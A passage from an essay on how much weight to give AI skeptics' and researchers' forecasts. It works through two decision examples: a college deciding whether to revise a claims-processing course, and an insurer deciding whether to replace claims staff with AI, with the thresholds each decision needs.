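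Researchers' opinions still deserve some weight, particularly about which problems are hard. But a reader who trusts the skeptics less because of their record should also trust researchers less, because their median forecasts of when AI would do top-level mathematics were decades too late.

### What difference it makes to a planner

For some decisions the weight hardly matters. Suppose a college trains people to process insurance claims. Revising the course now would cost $100,000. If AI takes over the work within three years and the college has not prepared, it will lose $1 million. Revising pays if the chance of this is above

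100,000 / 1,000,000 = 10%

A planner who trusts the skeptics might put the chance at 40%, and one who doesn't might say 80%. Both should revise the course.

Now suppose an insurer is thinking of replacing its claims staff. If the AI proves dependable, the insurer gains $1 million. If not, it loses $2 million on mistakes and rehiring. Replacing them pays only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

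p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

so p has to be above two-thirds. Here 40% and 80% lead to opposite decisions, and the relevant skeptical argument is the one about reliability. Marcus writes of a "Klarna effect", after the Swedish payments company, in which firms rehire people after making extravagant claims for AI.

The insurer can run the system alongside its staff on a few thousand randomly chosen claims and count the errors, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's general view of deep learning. The college has to plan without such a test, because the system it is planning for doesn't exist yet and might never exist.
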